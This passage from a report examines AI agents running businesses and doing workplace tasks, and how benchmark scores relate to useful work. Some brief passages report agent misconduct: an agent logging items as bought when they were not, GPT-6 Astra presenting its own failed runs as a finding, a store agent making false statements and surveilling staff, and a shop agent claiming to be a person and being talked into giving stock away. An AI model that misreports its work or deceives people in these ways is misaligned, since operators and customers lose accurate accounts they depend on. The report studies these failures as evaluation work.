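Both organisers have a stake in the results. AI Engineer's *Andon Labs* says the company's main customers are AI labs, and Y Combinator's *Andon Labs* describes its business as "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". MMM-Bench also ran on Pion, Andon Labs' own platform for such organisations. Bottleneck Labs benefits from the attention a striking failure attracts, but it has published the full records of its 72-hour trial, so outsiders can check whether the worst episodes were typical.

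### A shop in an office

The longest series of live trials began in 2025 with Project Vend. Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop with a refrigerator in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through Anthropic's messaging system. Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

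The shop lost money. Anthropic reports that the agent did not accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It gave Anthropic's employees a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. It lost the most by selling metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It also briefly claimed to be a person and promised to deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer.

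Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools, including customer records and a display of what each item had cost. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was a simple procedure that made the agent research prices and delivery times before quoting them.

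Adding another agent as chief executive helped less. It cut discounts by about 80% but tripled refunds, and it approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects the shop made money in spite of its chief executive, which ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses.

The improvement in profit is probably real, but its cause is unclear. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during the same period, and its employees had started to get tired of pressing the agent for discounts. The customers were also unusual. Many tried to trick the agent for fun, which made the job harder than running an ordinary office shop. But they were also colleagues who liked novelty goods, and the shop didn't have to attract them from the street.

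People also continued to rescue the agents from bad decisions. The shopkeeper and chief executive agents were both ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. Anthropic then let journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* test the shop, which had made money from well-meaning customers. The journalists talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

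Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of larger businesses. It gave one called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and the goal of making a profit, as KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports. Luna hired staff, but got their schedules wrong and placed large, unnecessary orders. *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, also reports that Luna made false statements, surveilled employees and tried to hire somebody in Afghanistan by mistake.

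Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, recounts that another agent ordered 120 eggs for the café, which had no stove. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* reports that Gemini lost $6,000 running the café before a GPT model replaced it. These trials put employees at risk as well as customers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes one safeguard at the San Francisco shop, where Andon Labs itself employs the two full-time workers and guarantees their pay whether or not Luna succeeds.

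Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' chief executive, told Lichtenberg that after a year of the office vending machine, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." This may be true of such a simple business, but he gave no figures for a machine run by a person. But when about 25 journalists at *Fortune* magazine tested an Andon Labs agent by sending it requests, it lost track of several orders and recorded some items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before the items were needed. Petersson said that agents do well with a single task but struggle with a hundred at once.

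### Customers made of software

Simulations put no strangers at risk, and researchers can repeat them under the same conditions. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate prices, and cope with late deliveries, dishonest offers and demands for refunds. Sales depend on price, season, weather and day of the week.

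A $2 daily fee prevents the problem MMM-Bench had with inactivity. An agent that does nothing runs out of money after 250 days, so it can't beat one that makes even a small profit.

By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance over five runs, at $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 at $11,182. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year. GPT-6 Astra's average was about a quarter of that, but nobody appears to have tested the estimate by playing the full year.

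GPT-6 Astra succeeded in the simulation, but its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, sold nothing in MMM-Bench. The tests differ too much for this to prove the simulation wrong. A simulated vending machine already has a location and passing customers, whereas agents in the live trials had to find a product people wanted and bring those people to a new website. The agents were worst at finding customers, which Vending-Bench 2 mostly leaves out.

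*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts an agent in charge of a fictional software company with $1 million and no customers for 500 simulated days. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, pays for research and negotiates with large clients. It sells to 26 groups of simulated customers, each with its own budget and standards. A customer subscribes if the product's quality exceeds the minimum that customer would accept at the price. The agent never sees these minimums and has to infer them from sales, cancellations and complaints.

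Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished with more than the original $1 million, and none of them did so consistently across three runs. Many other runs ended in bankruptcy. Opus 4.8 built up a large customer base and a cash reserve, then became more passive and at one point had no customers. A three-day trial would have shown only the start of that run.

Every model also did worse than a program that followed fixed rules. This gives CEO-Bench a baseline that the live trials lack, although whoever wrote the rules may have known more than the agents about how the simulated market worked.

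Chen and colleagues object that Vending-Bench uses a language model to play the suppliers, so an agent can win better terms with promises that a real supplier wouldn't believe. CEO-Bench avoids this by deciding almost everything with explicit formulas. But its customers can react only in ways that its designers thought of. Those customers couldn't, for example, complain publicly about spam unless somebody had written that into the simulation.

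Agents may also behave differently if they recognise they are in a simulation. Andon Labs has tried to reduce this risk with what ZenML calls "digital clones", which copy the state of a real business and simulate what happens next. Researchers could copy the café on the morning of the egg order and see how often an agent repeats the mistake. The starting point is realistic, but the customers who arrive afterwards are still simulated.

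### A fairer live trial

A better version of MMM-Bench would give teams of people the same $1,000, accounts and rules as the agents. Some teams and agents should also get the same business idea, such as funeral programmes, to separate the choice of idea from the ability to carry it out. Running the test for six months would give customers time to come back or ask for a refund, and the organisers could publish monthly results to show whether early losses were turning into profits.

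Five businesses per model are too few. Based on the spread of losses in MMM-Bench, a trial would need about 25 businesses per model for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between Claude and Astra. Profits over six months could vary even more, which would require more businesses.

The organisers should subtract the cost of computing and any human help from the profit, and include on the scoreboard a business that does nothing. If most agents and human teams lose to it, the trial is probably too short or the market too hard to show much about their ability.

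The organisers should count harms the same way for agents and people, because human salespeople also send spam and exaggerate. For example, reviewers who don't know whether an agent or a person ran a business could read a sample of its messages and count how many contain a false statement. The organisers also need to decide in advance when they will shut a business down, and they should record any business they shut down as a failure in the results. Otherwise, the worst agents would drop out of the average, and the model behind them would look better than it was.

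The human teams would be the main expense. One person working half-time for six months at $25 an hour costs about $13,000, so 25 people would cost $325,000, compared with $25,000 in starting capital for their businesses.

It would be cheaper to begin with vending machines. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says the company had already installed seven of them in the offices of AI and related companies. Agents could run half of a group of machines and human managers the other half, with the same suppliers and budgets. They could swap machines every month so that neither side benefited all year from an office with high demand. Comparing their results would also help check Petersson's claim that people couldn't do much better.

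## Judging whether a higher score means more useful work

Most companies that use agents give them individual jobs, such as preparing the Monday lead list, rather than a whole business to run. They want to know whether this leaves them better off. A benchmark score shows only whether the output passed the test. The benefit to the company also depends on whether the person who requested the work would accept it, whether using the agent saved time or money, and whether the organisation kept using it.

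A high score doesn't guarantee that the output is usable, that it saves time, or that the firm will keep using the agent. A list of clinics might score 92 out of 100 and still be useless to the sales manager because it includes the firm's largest customer. She might accept a list that took her longer to check than her assistant used to spend writing one. Or the firm might save an hour a week but drop the agent because nobody has time to set it up for a new sales region.

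### Working code that nobody could use

In August 2025, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, compared whether an agent's code passed tests with whether a software project could accept it. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, whose maintainers decide which changes to accept. Each task had taken the maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR ran the agent's code through tests that the original developers had written and the agent had not seen. A person also read a sample of the submissions to judge whether the project could accept them without much further work.

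The code passed the tests in 38% of attempts. METR read 15 submissions, including four that had passed, and found none ready to use. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had documentation below the project's standard. Maintainers have good reason to require both when hundreds of people contribute to the code, though METR notes that many software projects are less strict. Four submissions are also a very small sample. Even if half of all passing code were acceptable, all four would be rejected one time in 16.

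METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a submission usable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. These figures imply an average of about 48 minutes for the 11 that failed, while a maintainer took about 78 minutes to do an average task from scratch. A failing draft might therefore have saved half an hour, and a passing one would still have needed about a third of the time it takes to do the task from scratch. The estimates are rough, and the people who made them could see the finished human version, which someone repairing the code would not have.

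The 38% figure is out of date, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet is from early 2025. But the reason for the gap may well still apply. The tests checked only what the code did, while the maintainers also cared whether other people could work with it.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate itself

Epoch AI has tested newer models on its own work, judging the results by the standard it expects of employees. In the set-up Mantell and Stewart describe, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, roughly the information a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

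Hong, Burnham and Bye report in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65% of the rubric. But Epoch could not use the output as delivered for any of the tasks. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if a person had submitted it.

This is a strict standard, because employees' drafts need revising too. A researcher at Epoch AI who tried to automate his own job in February 2026 gave Claude Opus 4.5 two rounds of feedback on an article, with about forty comments in all, because his own articles usually get a lot of comments from colleagues. The model added missing graphs and links but introduced new problems, and so many small errors remained that he preferred to rewrite the article from scratch. A draft with one wrong number would also count as needing revision, but he could have fixed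 that in a minute.

Some faults are much harder to find than to fix. In one of the October tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, and an editor who only improved the wording would have published this false result.

An agent can earn much more than 65% partial credit and still leave most tasks unfinished. Rox, a company that sells AI software to sales teams, tested 49 models on 36 sales tasks. According to EconoTimes' *Rox’s Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%* (2026), most leading models averaged about 85% to 91% partial credit, but the best fully completed only about 30% of the tasks. Rox has a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose models fall short, though long rubrics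 ordinarily produce this pattern.

Epoch has adopted automation for one kind of work that a model passed in testing, making basic charts. Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Hong and colleagues removed that task from the test, and Epoch now partly automates it in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, the average score could stay near 65% for years while agents take over more of the work. The number of tasks removed would measure progress better than the average.

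In November, Epoch tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of general AI capabilities. Yet Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard. Epoch is a small research organisation with particular tastes, and a company that needs plainer work might accept more of the models' output.

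### Time saved and time lost

METR has also tried to measure how much time AI saves. In a randomised trial from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 20% longer to complete tasks when they used AI tools. At that rate, a 78-minute task would take about 94 minutes. METR's repair estimates would suggest a saving instead, but they leave out the time developers spend writing instructions, waiting, and reading code they didn't write. The developers in the trial also used AI as they worked rather than handing over whole tasks.

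This result is also out of date, and METR has had trouble replacing it. It began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they don't trust the data. Many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If the people who gain most from AI stay away, the trial will underestimate the average gain. Suppose half of all developers save 40% of their time and the other half save 10%. The true average is 25%, but a trial that attracts only the second group will find 10%.

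METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part. Some developers ran several agents at once, so it was unclear how much time each task took. The refusals show that these developers liked working with AI, which doesn't mean it saved them time.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a November 2026 pilot, avoided the refusals by giving everybody AI. Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave each person eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which is 1.8 times as fast.

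Random assignment makes this fairly good evidence that the newer model caused the speed-up, but it covers only one task and doesn't show how either group would have done without AI. The newer model scored 15.8% on RLI and the older one 4.2%, so the higher score did go with faster work. But the score was nearly four times as high while the work was less than twice as fast, and the task is too different from the work in RLI for anyone to convert points into hours.

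OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports on tasks that the company's researchers delegated to agents. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. These are real requests from people who wanted the results, which is a great advantage over an invented test. But researchers choose what to delegate. If they hand over only what they expect an agent to manage, 46% is too high for their work as a whole. If they have been delegating harder tasks as the agents improve, the rise since March understates the improvement.

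An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), explains how the company measured success up to July. Another AI agent classified the outcomes, and OpenAI excluded those that could not be determined. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. A benchmark that allows no human help might have marked many of these tasks as failures, even though the researchers got what they wanted.

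OpenAI's researchers have adopted agents. At list prices, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. Over 250 working days, the October figure comes to $600,000 a year, so an outside company with the same usage would need very large savings to justify the bill. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, and its researchers have little reason to economise. In August they ran a record number of experiments per researcher, but they also had much more computing power than in 2025, so agents can't explain the whole increase.

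METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines the effect of AI assistance on a whole organisation's output. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and relies largely on tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the most important part of the argument that AI caused the acceleration.

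### When delegation pays

A buyer can calculate how often an agent has to succeed to save the buyer money. Suppose a professional charges $600 for a job, which is close to RLI's average price. The buyer first spends $50 on an agent and $60 on checking its work, then pays the professional $600 only if the work isn't good.

With P for the professional's price, A for the cost of the agent, C for the cost of checking and s for the chance of success, the expected saving per job is

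s × P − A − C

Delegation pays if this is more than zero, which means that s must be greater than

(A + C) ÷ P = (50 + 60) ÷ 600 = 18%

If the agent costs $150, the threshold is (150 + 60) ÷ 600, or 35%. Fable 5's 15.8% on RLI would be below both thresholds. StartupBench's 30% would be between them if its jobs had similar prices and its pass mark matched what buyers accept.

An extra ten points on a benchmark is therefore worth different amounts at different levels, and scores can rise for a long time without any visible economic effect before they start to matter quite suddenly. With the $50 agent, a rise from 5% to 15% is worth nothing to this buyer, who would still go straight to the professional. A rise from 15% to 25% saves the buyer $40 per job, and each further ten points saves another $60.

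An agent with a low average success rate can still be worth using for some jobs. Suppose a buyer has 100 jobs at $600 each, of which 20 are logos and 80 are videos. The agent succeeds on 60% of the logos and 5% of the videos, or 16% of all the jobs. Delegating everything to the $50 agent loses $1,400, while delegating only the logos saves $5,000.

OpenAI's agents show a similar spread. According to a TechRadar article on the company's figures (Udinmwen, 2026), they succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex tasks involving the code that runs finished models. Separate scores for each kind of work would help a buyer much more than a more precise average.

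### Useful failures and costly successes

The calculation assumes that failed work is worthless and that the checker always recognises it. It also assumes that the checker never rejects good work, that delay costs nothing, and that successful work needs no changes. Relaxing these assumptions one at a time can move the threshold a long way in either direction:

| Assumption | Success rate needed with a $50 agent | Success rate needed with a $150 agent |
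|---|---:|---:|
| Failures are worthless and always caught | 18% | 35% |
| A failed draft saves $100 of the professional's work | 2% | 22% |
| A failed draft wastes another $100 of the buyer's time | 30% | 44% |
| Successful work still needs $200 of repairs | 28% | 53% |
| The checker misses one failure in ten, at a cost of $3,000 each | 42% | 54% |

The first two changes concern the value of a failed draft, F, which can be positive or negative. The expected saving becomes

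s × P + (1 − s) × F − A − C

If F is greater than A + C, delegation saves money even if the agent never succeeds. METR's figures show that this is possible: a failed draft that saves 30 minutes out of 78 saves 38% of the work, or about $230 on a $600 job, which would cover even the $150 agent and the checking. However, a freelancer may not offer a discount for repairing somebody else's draft, and may charge extra for working out what went wrong. A failed draft can also have negative value, as it did for the Epoch researcher who wrote forty comments and then started again.

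The $200 repair also comes from METR's estimates, in which code that passed the tests still took about a third of the original working time to repair. A buyer who reads a 30% benchmark score as a 30% chance of finished work would expect to save $70 per job with the $50 agent. If every passing result needs $200 of repairs, the saving falls to $10.

Missed failures can do the most damage. At a 30% success rate, the $50 agent fails on 70% of jobs, and a checker who misses one failure in ten lets through a bad result on 7% of all jobs. If each bad result costs $3,000, the $70 saving becomes a $98 loss. In the *DAYJOB* tax case, for example, the agent left out a deadline that affects a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. Professionals make mistakes too, so a buyer should count only the losses beyond those a professional would have caused.

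On a small job, checking can cost more than the agent saves, even when its work is perfect. Suppose the sales manager's assistant spends two hours preparing the Monday list at $30 an hour, which costs $60. An agent prepares it for $25, but the assistant then spends four minutes checking each of the twenty clinics, which costs another $40. The firm now pays $65 a week, $5 more than before.

The firm could cut the total to $35 by checking only five clinics. But a sample of five has only a one-in-four chance of including a single bad contact, so this makes sense only if the agent has proved reliable over many runs or bad contacts do little harm. The firm saves cash only if it pays the assistant for fewer hours. Otherwise, the benefit depends on what the assistant does with the spare time.

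### Continued use

People stop using a tool for many reasons, but repeated use at least suggests that the first attempt wasn't a waste. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) examines how people use ChatGPT for tasks outside their own occupation, as when a marketer asks it to write code. According to 财联社's *OpenAI最新研究* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, a worker who had done such a task with ChatGPT one month had a 23.6% chance of doing it again the next. The chance was 8.4% for similar workers who had not done it the month before.

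The difference doesn't show that trying a task causes people to adopt it, because the marketer who asked for code probably needed code more to begin with. It also doesn't show that the other 76.4% were dissatisfied, since some of them may have needed the task only once.

OpenAI also followed about 6,200 workers and found that repeat tasks of this kind, meaning ones the worker had tried before, rose from 13.1% of their AI activity in April to 25.9% in July. Some of that rise is probably automatic, because the longer researchers follow a worker, the more tasks count as repeats.

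Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, compare AI adoption with AI ability. To measure adoption, they matched about 790,000 work-related ChatGPT conversations from a public collection to the US government's list of occupational tasks. To measure ability, they had the model Kimi-k2.5 generate almost 5,000 workplace scenarios in nine occupations and then attempt them. It made about 60% of the required tool calls correctly and averaged 4.08 out of 5 for following the intended workflow. They conclude that agents can do more than people use them for.

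The comparison is weak, though they may be right. The conversations include many with models as old as GPT-3.5, whereas Kimi-k2.5 is from 2026, so part of the gap may reflect the time between them. Kimi-k2.5 also simulated the tools and the user in its own test, and the scenarios didn't require finished files such as documents or slides. A high workflow score therefore doesn't show that an employer would accept the result. Even if the gap is real, the index doesn't show why it exists. Companies may be slow to notice what agents can do, or they may have found that an agent that gets four out of five steps right still doesn't finish the job.

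A field experiment with 515 start-ups gives better evidence about the first explanation. Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning gave some of the firms examples of how other companies had reorganised their work around AI (Nordqvist, 2026, *Startups given examples of AI workflows found more uses for the technology*). These firms found 44% more possible uses for AI than the comparison group, completed 12% more tasks and were 18% more likely to acquire paying customers. The last figure is relative, so if half of the comparison firms had acquired a paying customer, 59% of the firms given examples would have. Revenue also rose, mostly among the more successful firms.

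The experiment varied what founders knew about using AI, not how capable the AI was. It suggests that companies can get more useful work from agents even if benchmark scores don't rise, and that adoption is slow partly because companies have to work out where agents fit. It can't show which part of the training helped. Some of the extra revenue may have come from founders thinking harder about how their business worked, whether or not they then used AI. The firms belonged to a programme for fast-growing start-ups, and an established company with fixed procedures might find it harder to reorganise.

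### Freelance work since ChatGPT

If agents do work that clients used to buy, demand for freelancers should eventually fall. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* reports a small early effect. After the AI releases of 2022, freelancers in the occupations most exposed to AI had 2% fewer contracts and 5% lower earnings, and experienced freelancers were among the hardest hit.

A larger and longer study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through more than two million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand in the most exposed categories fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared. Freelancers' education, job history and client ratings became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while their hourly rate became more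 useful.

A fall of 7% can be consistent with RLI, where the best agent completed only 2.5% of projects in October 2025. RLI left out writing because AI could already do much of it, and a client can stop hiring for a small job even if no agent can complete large ones. The growing importance of price has at least two possible explanations. Clients may think that AI makes expertise less necessary, or cheaper freelancers may be using AI to produce better work. In the second case, the freelancers have adopted AI and the clients are still paying people.

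The 7% figure is weaker evidence of cause than a randomised trial would provide, because nobody randomly assigned ChatGPT to some categories of work and not others. Comparing more exposed work with less exposed work removes the effect of changes that hit all freelancers equally, but not of a slump that happened to hit writing or programming harder. The long period and large number of contracts do make a chance result unlikely.

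Demand has also moved towards new kinds of work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Clients with large, complicated projects may be more likely to ask for AI skills, so this doesn't show that AI makes projects bigger. Both companies also benefit if people believe that AI creates work for freelancers. Still, a benchmark built from old freelance jobs can't include new kinds of jobs, so freelancers can't tell from a rising automation rate on those old jobs how much work will be left.

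A single company can get clearer evidence about its own work by randomly assigning who does it. Each Monday, the dental-software firm could toss a coin to decide whether the agent or the assistant prepares the list. It would record the time everyone spent, including on checking and repairs, whether the sales manager accepted the list, and how many contacts later proved wrong. After a year, it would have about 26 lists of each kind. If the time per list typically varies by half an hour from week to week, the firm would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a saving of about 23 minutes per list.
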